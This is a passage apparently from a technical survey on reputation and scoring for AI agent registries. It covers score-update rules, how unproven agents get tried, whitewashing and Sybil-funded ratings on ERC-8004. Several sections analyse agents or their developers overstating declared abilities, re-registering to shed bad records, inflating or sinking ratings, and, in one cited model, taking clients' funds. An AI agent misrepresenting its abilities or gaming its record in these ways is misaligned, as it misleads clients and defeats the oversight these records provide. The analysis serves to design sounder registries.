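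The reputation scores barely moved, averaging 0.488 after 50 rounds even though the average quality of the work was 0.82. Under the formula, an agent's reputation gradually approaches its average task score, so either the updates were very slow or late delivery pulled the task scores down.

Qi and colleagues also argue that agents have no reason to overstate their abilities, because the formula for an agent's expected gain subtracts a penalty for missing skills. But the formula uses the registered vector to determine which skills an agent lacks. An agent can therefore lower its calculated penalty by claiming a skill the task requires, whether or not it has that skill.

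### Exponential smoothing

The update rule in this design is a standard method called exponential smoothing. It is easier to analyze with a step a = 1 − μ:

new score = (1 − a) · old score + a · latest result

The latest result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each new task multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1 − a, so the declaration's weight is 1 at registration, 1 − a after one task, (1 − a)² after two and (1 − a)ⁿ after n. If an agent declares c but truly succeeds with probability p, its expected score after n tasks is

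p + (c − p)(1 − a)ⁿ

*MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) uses this rule with a = 0.1 to track how well each agent in a small team performs on each kind of task. At that value, a declared score keeps 35% of the weight after 10 tasks, 12% after 20 and less than 1% after 50.

### Beta updating

Beta updating treats the declaration as m imaginary past tasks, in which the agent succeeded at exactly the rate it declared. After n real tasks with S successes, the score is

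(m·c + S) / (m + n)

The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a success rate and has two parameters. The registry starts them at m·c and m·(1 − c), then adds 1 to the first for each success and 1 to the second for each failure. The distribution's mean is the score above. The declaration's weight after n tasks is m/(m + n), so the expected score is

p + (c − p) · m/(m + n)

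*CADMAS-CTX*, a framework in which agents choose colleagues for parts of a task, sets its starting values this way. It builds on FIRE and TRAVOS, two 2006 models of trust between software agents. *SkillOrchestra* (2026), which chooses a model and tools for each step of a task, counts successes and failures for each skill in the same way. But its counts come from trial runs, not from what agents say they can do, so it has no declaration to override.

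Exponential smoothing and beta updating both move the score part of the way toward the latest result. Exponential smoothing always uses the same step, while the step in beta updating is 1/(m + n + 1), which shrinks as the record grows. With m = 10, the first task moves the score 1/11 of the way and the hundredth moves it 1/110 of the way.

### A false claim against an accurate one

Suppose agent A declares a success rate of 0.95 but its actual rate is 0.60, while agent B accurately declares 0.75. A client who trusts the declarations will choose A and get 15 more failures per 100 tasks than with B.

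B's expected score stays at 0.75 under both rules because its declaration is accurate. With smoothing at a = 0.1, A's expected score falls below B's when

0.60 + 0.35 × 0.9ⁿ < 0.75

This takes 9 tasks, though after 8 the score is already down to 0.751. With Beta updating, the condition is

0.60 + 0.35 × m/(m + n) < 0.75, which simplifies to n > 4m/3

A's expected score falls below B's after 14 tasks if the declaration counts as 10 imaginary tasks, and after 3 tasks if it counts as 2.

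| Tasks A has completed | Smoothing, a = 0.1 | Beta, m = 10 | Beta, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

If clients send every task to A until its score drops below B's, a delay of 9 tasks leads to between one and two extra failures, and a delay of 14 leads to about two. Only graded tasks count toward the delay, so if A accepts 200 leases before any client reports a result, clients can expect 30 more failures than B would have produced, whichever rule the registry uses.

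The table shows averages, and A's actual score could be quite different. With m = 2, A's score after three tasks is below 0.75 only 35% of the time, because two successes are enough for a score of 0.78.

### The price of fast correction

A rule that quickly corrects a false declaration also reacts strongly to luck. In exponential smoothing, the latest result has weight a, the one before it a(1 − a), and so on. When the declaration's weight has faded, the variance of the score is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squares of these weights, which gives a standard deviation of

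√(p(1 − p) · a/(2 − a))

For agent A with a = 0.1, this is about 0.11 and never gets smaller. Even after A has completed thousands of tasks, its score is as noisy as a plain average of 19 tasks.

The standard deviation of agent B's score is about 0.10. If both agents keep working, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.15, the same as the true gap between them. A would therefore have the higher score roughly 16% of the time, even long after its false declaration had stopped affecting its score. A step of 0.02 would cut A's standard deviation to 0.05, but A's expected score would then take 42 tasks to fall below B's instead of 9.

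Beta updating avoids this permanent noise. With m = 10, the standard deviation of A's score falls to 0.045 after 100 tasks and keeps shrinking. But a small m makes early scores unstable. If an agent truthfully declares 0.95 and fails its first task, its score drops to 0.63 with m = 2, compared with 0.86 with m = 10.

The best m depends on how accurate declarations usually are. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which uses Beta updating to choose among an agent's skills, describes the trade-off. A starting estimate biases the score but makes it less variable, so it can help when results are few and do harm when it is badly wrong. For agents A and B, the typical (root mean square) error in the score after five tasks would be:

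| | Declaration ignored | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, false declaration | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Agent B, accurate declaration | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Even A's false declaration makes the score slightly more accurate when it counts as only two tasks (m = 2). Five results are so noisy that moving the score slightly toward 0.95 removes more error than it adds. At m = 10, the false declaration increases error, but the accurate one reduces it by far more. A registry could choose m by checking how closely earlier declarations matched later results, and could use a smaller m for developers who have overstated before.

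### What updating added in MetaCogAgent

Wang and Shu tested their system on 700 tasks in reasoning, retrieval, coding, mathematics and common sense. The team had three agents, all running GPT-4 with different instructions. Before a task, an agent states its confidence, and the system combines that with the agent's record on the same kind of task:

combined confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × recorded success rate

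If the result is too low, the system asks the other agents for their confidence and gives the task to the one with the highest combined figure. If none of them is confident enough, all three agents attempt the task and vote.

| System | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One agent | 65.3% |
| Routing by keywords | 70.2% |
| AutoGen, an existing framework for agent teams | 73.7% |
| All three agents vote on every task | 77.1% |
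| MetaCogAgent without updating the records | 79.2% |
| Full MetaCogAgent | 82.4% |

Even without updating, MetaCogAgent did better than all four other systems. Updating the records added 3.2 points, or about 22 tasks out of 700. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of that gain. Step size made little difference, with accuracy staying between 80.3% and 82.4% for steps from 0.01 to 0.3.

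The formula also never fully replaces an agent's stated confidence with its record. Suppose agent A states 95% confidence before every task, and the system has correctly estimated its success rate at 60%. A's combined confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81, still ahead of B's 0.75. A would fall behind B only if its recorded success rate dropped below 45%. The system raises the required confidence when stated confidence and the record differ by more than 0.3, but for A it rises only from 0.50 to 0.57.

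Giving stated confidence a fixed weight is reasonable within a cooperative team. An agent can state a different confidence for each task, while its record is the same for all of them, and accuracy fell by 4.3 points when Wang and Shu removed stated confidence. In an open registry, where agents compete for fees, the same formula would permanently favor any seller willing to overstate its confidence.

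### One score or many

As with tests before listing, separate scores for each skill are more useful to clients than one overall score, but they take more results to estimate.

*SkillOrchestra* identifies skills from task results. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same question, and a language model describes the ability that made the difference. If an agent's results within one skill vary widely, the skill becomes a candidate for splitting. If each agent has similar results on two skills, the two become candidates for merging. When a task arrives, the system estimates which skills it needs and picks the agent with the best balance of success rate and cost.

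SkillOrchestra averaged 47.4% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for Router-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Router-R1 sent 98% of its calls to one large model. On FRAMES, a benchmark of research questions, SkillOrchestra scored 84.3% and cost $72.70, while ToolOrchestra, also trained by reinforcement learning, scored 76.3% and cost $92.70.

These gains come from the whole system, which also learns when to search, write code or answer. A smaller test on 100 FRAMES tasks isolates the effect of detailed skills. When the system had only broad skills, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.4% and the cost rose from $9.30 to $15.10. With so few tasks, the difference in accuracy could be chance.

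Detailed scores can also be based on very few attempts. In one of SkillOrchestra's published examples, a Llama model has a score of 100% on one type of number theory problem, but solved only 3 of 20 problems overall. It also has nonzero scores on two other skills, so the 100% probably comes from one success in one attempt. Beta updating would never produce exactly 100%, so the example apparently shows raw success rates. If the registry started each score with two imaginary tasks, one of them a success, a single real success would raise the score to 67%.

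*CADMAS-CTX* keeps separate records for easy and hard tasks within the same skill. In its test on 200 coding problems, GPT-4o solved 91% of the easier ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%, but on the harder ones GPT-4o solved 38% and Claude solved 57%. A single coding score for each model would hide most of the gap on the harder problems.

The framework was then tested on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real software issues, using one agent suited to quick edits and another to work across a whole project. With one score per skill, the system resolved 22.3% of the issues. With separate records for isolated and interconnected issues, it resolved 26.5%, and adding a penalty for uncertain scores raised this to 31.4%. Nearly all of the overall gain came from interconnected issues, where the rate rose from 8.4% to 24.8% because the system stopped sending them to the quick-edit agent.

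There was also a gain on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks with three levels of difficulty, but the published figures can't all be right, because the overall score would require more successes at level 2 than there were tasks at that level. Accuracy reportedly fell from 44.2% to 39.5% when the number of categories rose from 3 to 12. That is weak evidence given the errors, although a fall is statistically expected because each category then has fewer results. If a translator's 200 results cover ten skills at three levels of difficulty, each category has about seven results. For an agent with a true success rate of 75%, the standard error would be 16 percentage points, too large to tell A from B. CADMAS-CTX reduces this problem by filling an empty category with evidence from a neighboring one, weighted as at most two imaginary tasks.

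### Adjusting for difficulty

Ranking agents by raw success rate can underrate those that accept hard tasks. Suppose one translator receives only long contracts and succeeds on 60% of them, while another receives only short notices and succeeds on 80%. The first may still be the better translator, because long contracts are harder to translate.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, handles this by estimating an ability θ for each agent and a difficulty β for each task. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, assumes that

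chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

If long contracts have a difficulty of 1 and short notices have a difficulty of −1, the first translator's ability is about 1.4 and the second's is 0.4. The model predicts that the first would succeed on 92% of short notices and the second on 35% of long contracts.

This adjustment matters only if agents attempt different tasks. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, every agent attempted all 250 tasks four times, and the ranking by estimated ability followed the ranking by raw success rate. Agents in a registry usually receive different tasks, and those tasks differ more if the registry sends the hardest work to the strongest agents.

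Difficulty is also harder to estimate in a registry. If only one agent translates a particular lease and fails, we can't tell from the result alone whether the lease was hard or the agent was weak. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution for coding tasks by predicting a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution. On all four coding benchmarks they studied, their method predicted success on new tasks better than each agent's average success rate did.

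Clients seldom supply a reference solution with an order, since if they had one they wouldn't need the agent. For leases, a registry could start with simpler features, such as the document's length and whether it is a scan. It would still need graded results from several agents on similar leases to learn how much each feature matters.

### Credit for shared work

Many tasks involve several agents. Suppose one agent reads a scanned lease, another translates it and a third formats the result. If they succeed independently 95%, 90% and 99% of the time, the finished document is correct about 85% of the time. A registry that records the joint result for each agent will list all three at about 85%, which makes the formatter look much worse than it is and hides that the translator causes most of the failures.

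Qi and colleagues divide a complex task into subtasks, assign each one to an agent and score the skills that the subtask requires. In their example, one agent reads a grocery list, another sorts the items and a third emails the result. This works if someone can grade each part. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a study of how models rely on imperfect partners, similarly argues that work that isolates each partner's contribution gives better evidence for later delegation than a joint outcome does.

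If nobody can grade each agent's work separately, the registry can estimate an agent's contribution by changing the team and comparing the results. SkillOrchestra does this in trial runs that vary the agent used for a particular kind of step. *SkillSmith* (2026) randomly leaves out some of an agent's packaged skills during training to estimate how much each contributes on average. To compare translators of leases, a client could send the same documents through two teams that differ only in the translator. This would double the cost of those orders, and detecting a small difference between translators would take many documents.

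### Records after an upgrade

An agent's record reflects the versions that did the recorded tasks. Suppose the lease translator has succeeded on 180 of 200 tasks, and its developer then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 60% of the time. The registry's treatment of the old results determines how many more tasks it takes for the translator's expected score to fall below a rival's score of 0.75.

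| Treatment of the old record | Further tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Beta updating, all 200 results kept | 201 |
| Beta updating, old success rate counted as 10 tasks | 11 |
| Exponential smoothing, a = 0.1, starting from 0.90 | 7 |
| New record, developer declares 0.90, m = 2 | 3 |

Keeping all past results protects a worse version for far too long and also holds back a better one. If the upgrade had raised the success rate from 60% to 90%, the translator would likewise need 201 tasks to pass the rival, and its developer would have a strong reason to register it as a new agent.

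If a registry deletes all earlier results after each update, an agent that changes models every month might never build up a useful record, and a developer could erase bad results by releasing a trivial update.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the old success rate but give it less weight, as in the table's second row. When *SkillSmith* edits a skill, the new version likewise inherits the old estimate of the skill's value, but with greater uncertainty, so new results change it faster.

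If the registry knows which model an agent uses, it may be able to predict the effect of an upgrade. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into one part for its language model and another for its scaffold, the surrounding prompts and tools:

ability = model ability + scaffold ability

They used this to predict results for new combinations of models and scaffolds that had each appeared separately in the data. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of typical tasks, and its developer switches to a model whose ability is 0.5 higher. Under the Rasch model, its predicted success rate rises to 79%, which the registry could use as the starting value for the new record. But the method doesn't work when the model is undisclosed, and a developer who names one model may be running another.

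When developers don't announce changes, the registry has to continuously reduce the weight of old results. Exponential smoothing already does this, although Wang and Shu list model updates as an open problem for their system. Beta updating can do it too if the registry multiplies both counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the record never contains more than about 10 tasks' worth of evidence. The rule then behaves much like smoothing with a = 0.1, and the score keeps fluctuating however many results come in.

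CADMAS-CTX doesn't discount old results. In simulations, it sent 4.2% of tasks to the wrong agent after a sudden drop in ability and 8.3% when abilities rose and fell repeatedly. The framework's author, Qiao, attributes the second figure to old results left in the record and suggests discounting them. A central system did worse in both cases, but it updated its records only once every 20 tasks, which put it at a disadvantage.

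A registry that discounts old results also has to decide what replaces them. *BOTS* (2025), which tracks a model's success rate on different tasks during training, moves the old counts back toward their starting values. If a registry did this with the developer's declaration as the starting value, a false claim would regain influence as the evidence against it aged. In Chiu and colleagues' simulated labor market, reputation instead starts from the whole community's average score on each type of task. An agent can't raise that average much by exaggerating its own abilities.

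## Agents with little or no record

Task results can correct an agent's declared score only if the agent gets tasks. A registry that ranks agents by score sends its first tasks to the agents that declare the highest scores, so declarations still determine which agents get a chance to build a record.

### Good agents that nobody tries

Suppose agent C accurately declares that it succeeds on 70% of leases. Agent D's developer tested it on ten unusually hard contracts and declared 50% because D got five right, but D would succeed on 85% of the leases that clients send. The registry uses Beta updating, counts each declaration as ten imaginary tasks and sends every lease to the agent with the higher score.

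C gets the first lease, and its score stays near 70%. D's score stays at 50% because D has no results. D gets a lease only if C's score falls below 50%, which happens only if C's failures at some point outnumber its successes by five. The chance of that is (0.3/0.7)⁵, or about 1.4%. Otherwise, clients get 15 more failures per 100 leases than they need to, and the registry's records don't show it.

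An agent with an overstated score is given the tasks that disprove it, but one with an understated score is not, so even a cautious developer has a reason to exaggerate. Giving declarations the weight of two tasks instead of ten would raise D's chance of ever being tried to 43%, but whether D is tried would still depend on luck.

Some systems exclude agents before taking any results into account. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) assigns tasks within a team using a learning rule that chooses only from a short list of agents that best match the task. *CADMAS-CTX* considers only agents that declare the required skill.

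The problem gets worse when agents can take many jobs at once. In the labor market that Chiu and colleagues simulated, this let the agents with the best reputations take a disproportionate share of the work. Jobs were spread more evenly when the market involved more skills and agents had a separate reputation for each. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one skill to 0.24 with 64.

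### Rules for trying unproven agents

The simplest remedy is to reserve some tasks for trials. If the registry sends D 5% of all leases, D's expected score passes C's after 14 trials, which takes about 280 leases in total. But a fixed share doesn't depend on results, so D would keep getting 5% even if it failed every trial.

The ranking formula in *Internet 3.0* (2025) gives every agent a positive share of visibility, including agents that nobody has called. This doesn't guarantee them any tasks, because a client that always hires the first agent listed would never try those ranked lower.

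Upper-confidence-bound selection adds a bonus to each agent's success rate that shrinks as its record grows. In the version that Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, used as a reference, the score is

success rate + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of tasks assigned so far and n is the number this agent has received. The rule first tries every agent once, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

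Suppose C has succeeded on 70 of 100 leases and D on only two of its first four. (An agent with an 85% success rate does that badly 11% of the time.) The scores are

C: 0.70 + √(ln 104 / 100) = 0.92

D: 0.50 + √(ln 104 / 4) = 1.58

D gets the next lease. If it kept failing half the time, it would get about 24 more before C's score overtook its own.

Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. As described in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), it draws a random value from the current estimate for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose the registry starts both agents with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. C's draws then cluster around 0.70, while D's are spread widely around 0.50. D has the higher draw, and so gets the lease, about 17% of the time. Its share grows if it does well.

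*CADMAS-CTX* subtracts half a standard deviation from each agent's estimated success rate instead of adding a bonus, which gives C a score of 0.67 and D a score of 0.41. This makes sense for a client with one important contract, but if every client chose this way, D would probably never get a fifth lease.

Language models don't seem to explore well without help. Choi and colleagues had models assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two agents with success rates of 60% and 50%. The models saw both agents' records, and the instructions reminded them that an agent with few attempts might be underexplored. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one agent within a few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one.

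In a follow-up where the agents had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen2.5-7B still chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds in half the runs. Giving it the upper-confidence formula cut this to 23% of runs, and giving it the calculated scores cut it to zero. The models are old by late 2026, but the remedy is easy to apply, because a registry can calculate the scores itself and publish them beside each agent's card.

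### Who pays for failed trials

These rules assume that whoever is harmed by a failed trial also benefits from what it reveals. That is true of a company that sends thousands of leases through its own system. In a public registry, the client who receives a bad translation produces information that helps only later clients, so each client would prefer that someone else try the agent first.

If D succeeded only half the time, those 24 extra leases would produce about five more failures than C would have. The registry could refund the affected clients and spread the cost over everyone's fees, but a refund doesn't help a client who signs a mistranslated lease. D's developer could instead offer the trials at a discount, which is fairer to clients but harder on a developer with little money.

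In the safest trial, both agents translate the same lease and the client uses C's translation. The client loses nothing if D fails, but somebody has to pay for both translations and for grading D's.

### FlyRoute

In *FlyRoute* (May 2026), Li, Zhou and Wu use such duplicate trials in a system for company agents. They distrust profiles written by developers because developers struggle to describe an agent that is still changing or to choose examples that show its limits, and they rarely update a profile after registration.

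FlyRoute starts each agent with a short description and as few as five example queries. For each new query, a language model reads the agents' profiles, along with similar queries that each agent has handled well, and picks an agent. The system can then send the query to up to two more agents to learn about them, choosing those with the highest values of

U · R · (1 + 0.5 · (1 − R)), where U = 1 / (1 + √s)

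Here s is the number of successes in the agent's profile, and R, from 0 to 1, is how closely the query's wording matches those successes. U favors agents with few stored successes, so it is 0.33 for an agent with four and 0.09 for one with 100. Including R avoids wasting queries on agents unrelated to the subject, and the last factor favors queries that aren't near-copies of ones already stored.

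At these settings, that last factor, novelty, narrows the gap between a near-copy and a fresh query but never reverses it, because a closer match always gets a higher value. U counts only successes, so an agent that has failed 50 trials looks as unexplored as one that has had none. An upper-confidence bonus would have shrunk over those 50 trials.

A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and FlyRoute adds the query and answer to the agent's profile if the score is at least 0.7. After every 20 additions, a language model rewrites the agent's description. FlyRoute instructs this model to follow the newest evidence where it conflicts with the developer's text and not to invent abilities.

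The test used 1,298 real queries to four Huawei support agents. Accuracy is the share of these queries that the router sent to the agent named in the company's records.

| Profiles | All queries | Server hardware queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed descriptions only | 72.6% | 37.4% |
| Five example queries per agent added | 78.0% | 69.1% |
| After 500 training queries | 84.1% | 64.6% |
| After all 7,211 training queries | 89.8% | 81.3% |

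More than half of the 17-point gain came from server hardware, where the fixed descriptions had worked worst. For cloud services, routing with the fixed descriptions already sent 93.6% of queries to the right agent, and FlyRoute raised that to only 94.3%.

The method of choosing trials mattered mainly at the start.

| Trial method | After 500 queries | After 7,211 queries |
|---|---|---|
| FlyRoute's formula | 84.1% | 89.8% |
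| Random agents | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Trials at a fixed rate of 30% | 81.9% | 88.5% |
| No trials | 81.1% | 88.5% |

By the end, trials had added only 1.3 points, or 17 test queries. Most of the improvement came from recording successes, which a registry could do without exploration.

This is good evidence that profiles built from results can beat fixed descriptions, at least when the descriptions are short. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because all four agents started together and none had to compete with an established rival. The agents also covered different subjects, so the router had to recognize the topic rather than choose the better of two agents that do the same job. Li and colleagues note that they didn't test what happens when an agent changes, although handling such changes is one of their reasons for building the system.

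### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad record can re-register as a newcomer and take any chance offered to newcomers. The older literature calls this whitewashing.

Agent A from the previous section declares 95% but succeeds 60% of the time. If its declaration counts as ten tasks, A is expected to fall behind the honest agent B after 14 tasks. If A re-registers after 13, its estimated success rate returns to 95% and it stays ahead. A can keep B out of work indefinitely by repeating this, even though the update rule is working as designed.

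Exploration bonuses have the same weakness. Under the upper-confidence rule, an agent that succeeds half the time would get about 28 leases before C overtook it, and about 28 more if it registered again under a new name. Reserving a shared 5% of tasks for newcomers limits the harm to clients, but fake newcomers then take trials from real ones. If D had to share that 5% with 19 fakes, its 14 trials would take 5,600 orders instead of 280.

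Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can also take its clients' money before it leaves. If clients entrust it with v dollars, of which it can take a share θ, and its honest fee is a share f, then cheating gains it at least

(θ − f) · v − cost of starting again

in the short run. An agent that handles $1,000, could keep all of it and normally earns $100 would gain $900 minus that cost. Against this, it has to weigh the business it would lose. A better reputation raises both sides, because it brings in more future work and also more money to steal.

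An agent can lose a lot by starting again, even when a new identity is free. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's average score from the depth of its record. If clients send little work to agents with thin records, an agent that abandons a long record loses much of its work, even if its new identity soon has a good average.

### Why honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that some penalty on newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of players leaves and new players replace them.

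If players can't change their names, everyone can cooperate, because a player who cheats can expect punishment in the next round. If names are free, the cheat returns as a newcomer and escapes. The only deterrent is to make being a newcomer unpleasant, so established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept it as the price of joining. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average payoff per round is about

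1 − α / (2 − α)

With 10% turnover, that is 0.95, compared with 1 under fixed names.

Punishing newcomers only after someone has cheated works as long as nobody makes mistakes. But in a large population, somebody errs in almost every round, so newcomers would almost always be punished. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better. Established players must expect to do enough better than newcomers that they don't gain by cheating and returning as newcomers, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established players.

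The players in this model differ in behavior but not in skill. In a registry, distrust does further harm by delaying the discovery of agents like D.

### What each remedy costs a newcomer

| Remedy | What an honest newcomer gives up | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Money before the first job | Specialists with few clients |
| Low starting score | Income from early jobs | Good agents that can't afford discounts |
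| Verified owner | Some privacy | Developers who need anonymity |
| Evidence from other platforms | Little | Agents with no earlier record |

If A earns $5 per lease, each new identity brings it $65 before it has to leave, so an entry fee of $65 would remove the profit. This fee would hardly affect an honest translator that expects 500 orders, but it would keep out one that specializes in old land deeds and expects ten. Friedman and Resnick similarly note that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest players. In *AgentValve*, a new provider pays an entry fee for its first link to a trusted participant in the payment network.

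A low starting score can cost less. Suppose every newcomer starts at 50%, whatever it declares it can do, and this score carries the same weight as a record of ten tasks. Agent A no longer gains by starting over under a new identity, because its record of about 60% is better than the 50% it would start with. An honest agent with a 90% success rate needs 17 leases to pass agent B's 75%. If a correct translation is worth $10 to clients, the newcomer can compete by charging $2.50 less than B at first and reducing the discount as its score rises. The discounts add up to about $16.

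This works only if the starting score is low enough. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would still gain by returning under a new name with a starting score of 50%. Chiu and colleagues start newcomers at the community average, so every below-average agent would benefit from a new name. A newcomer also needs a way to get its first job. *Anduin* (2026) leaves a new provider unrated until a buyer with similar purchases has used it, which could take a long time. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, agents that bid but win nothing get some training and a public benchmark score, so they can build a reputation without waiting for a client.

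Verifying owners deals with re-registration most directly, because the registry can then link an owner's bad record to their next agent. Clients needn't learn the owner's name. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary check each person's identity and issue them one pseudonym per community, using cryptography that prevents even the intermediary from knowing whose pseudonym is whose. A registry would have to adapt this, since one developer may have good reason to run 50 agents. It could give each owner one permanent pseudonym and link all their agents to it, though a developer's early failure would then count against later, better agents.

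An established agent can avoid starting over on a new registry by using evidence from other platforms. In *Social Intermediaries*, Kahn argued for portable identities at a time when people had to build a new history on every website. Other registries can already read an agent's ERC-8004 identity and feedback. *The Trust Fabric* (2025) suggests that agents first build records inside closed industry groups, where members already know one another, and then selectively reveal those records to the public network.

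If owners can choose which records to share, the owner of a translator that succeeded on 90% of leases in one group and 55% in another would reveal only the first record. The receiving registry should require all of an owner's records or give partial ones little weight. It could also count 200 tasks from another platform as ten of its own, since that platform's leases may have been easier and its clients less strict.

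Importing records from other registries does not help an agent that has no record anywhere. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that having to establish a reputation can favor incumbents. Imported records extend that advantage to every registry that accepts them. RepuLink, the system in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), bases a newcomer's starting reputation on the reputations of the members who endorse it. That helps a new agent from a well-connected developer, but a good agent whose developer has no connections still has to find a first client without endorsements.

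## When the performance record is itself unreliable

Rules for updating scores, trying out newcomers and importing records all depend on the records being true. But most registries store reports about tasks they did not observe. A client who sees "95 out of 100" beside a lease-translation agent's name may not know whether the score came from a law firm, a monitoring program or the agent's own developer.

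A favorable report is evidence of quality only if good agents are more likely than poor ones to receive it. Suppose good translators succeed on 92% of leases, poor ones succeed on 55%, and every client reports honestly. A good translator is then about 1.67 times (0.92 / 0.55) as likely as a poor one to get a favorable report on a given lease, and about 170 times as likely to get ten in a row. If developers write the reports instead, good and poor translators are equally likely to have ten favorable reports, so a client learns nothing from them.

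### Conditions for a meaningful score

Xiong and colleagues examined the client feedback recorded under the ERC-8004 blockchain standard. Their study came out in June 2026, and they revised it in October. They argue that an agent's average rating deserves trust only if it meets four conditions:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few ratings can't move the average very far.
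- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They found that the ratings met none of these conditions. Even a score that met all four could be wrong, because a paying client can sincerely approve a mistranslated lease.

The study covers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the standard to May 13, 2026.

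| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

These blockchains probably hold most of the standard's records. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities across blockchains, puts the total at about 200,000 agents and 194,000 feedback records on more than 23 blockchains.

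On each of the three blockchains, no more than 15% of registered agents had a valid registration file that declared a service, so most offered little for a client to rate. The study's abstract calls these services "live", but the figure covers all declared services, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be lower. On Base, 41% of the agents with feedback had no registration file, so it is unclear what their reviewers were rating.

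### Ratings on different scales

ERC-8004 reviewers can use any scale and any tag, so the records mix different quantities. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Averaging revenue figures with satisfaction scores would make an agent's apparent quality depend on its sales.

Selecting records with the same tag doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, the middle half of the values tagged "review" ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A 4 out of 5 and an 80 out of 100 are equivalent ratings, but their raw values average 42. Under some other tags, every record has the same value, so the values carry no information. On Base, all 2,946 "trade" records had the value 0, and all 957 "miner-vouch" records had the value 1.

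Xiong and colleagues recommend a shared list of tags that specifies each tag's unit, permitted range and direction, so that software can determine whether a higher number is better. One modified version of the contracts already limits values to between 0 and 100. A shared list would make honest ratings comparable, but it would not prevent someone from submitting a false rating on the correct scale.

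### Why averages fail

A single rating can set an average to almost any value if the scale has no limits. For an agent with n ratings that average m, the one extra rating needed to move the average to a target τ is

(n + 1)τ − nm

Suppose the lease translator has 20 ratings averaging 80, and its developer wants to raise the average to 90. One more rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290 would be enough. A long record offers little protection, because ERC-8004 accepts values up to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

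If the registry caps ratings at 100, the developer needs several top ratings instead of one extreme value:

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

For the translator, this is 20 × 10 / 10 = 20. A cap therefore helps agents with long records, but few agents have a long record. The average rated agent had two records on Ethereum, about seven on BNB Smart Chain and about four on Base. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90.

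Capped ratings make it easier to lower a well-rated rival's average than to raise one's own. The translator would need 20 perfect scores to raise its average from 80 to 90, but three zeros would pull it below 70.

### Feedback without evidence of a task

An owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by sending the rating from a new wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. The contract doesn't require reviewers to have used the agent.

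Almost no reviewers attached the optional proof of payment or task link, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind used by x402, a payment protocol for software. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This check counts a payment to anyone, so it could include reviewers who never paid the agent they reviewed. It could also miss real clients who used a free agent or paid some other way.

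Some reviewers may also be monitoring services. Common tags include "liveness", "reachability" and "contractrisk", which a program can assess without hiring the agent. Such records can be useful, but a translation agent that always answers promptly may still translate badly.

### Common funding and Sybil identities

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. They traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet. If wallet A funded B, and B funded C, they placed B and C in the same group. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source.

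| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

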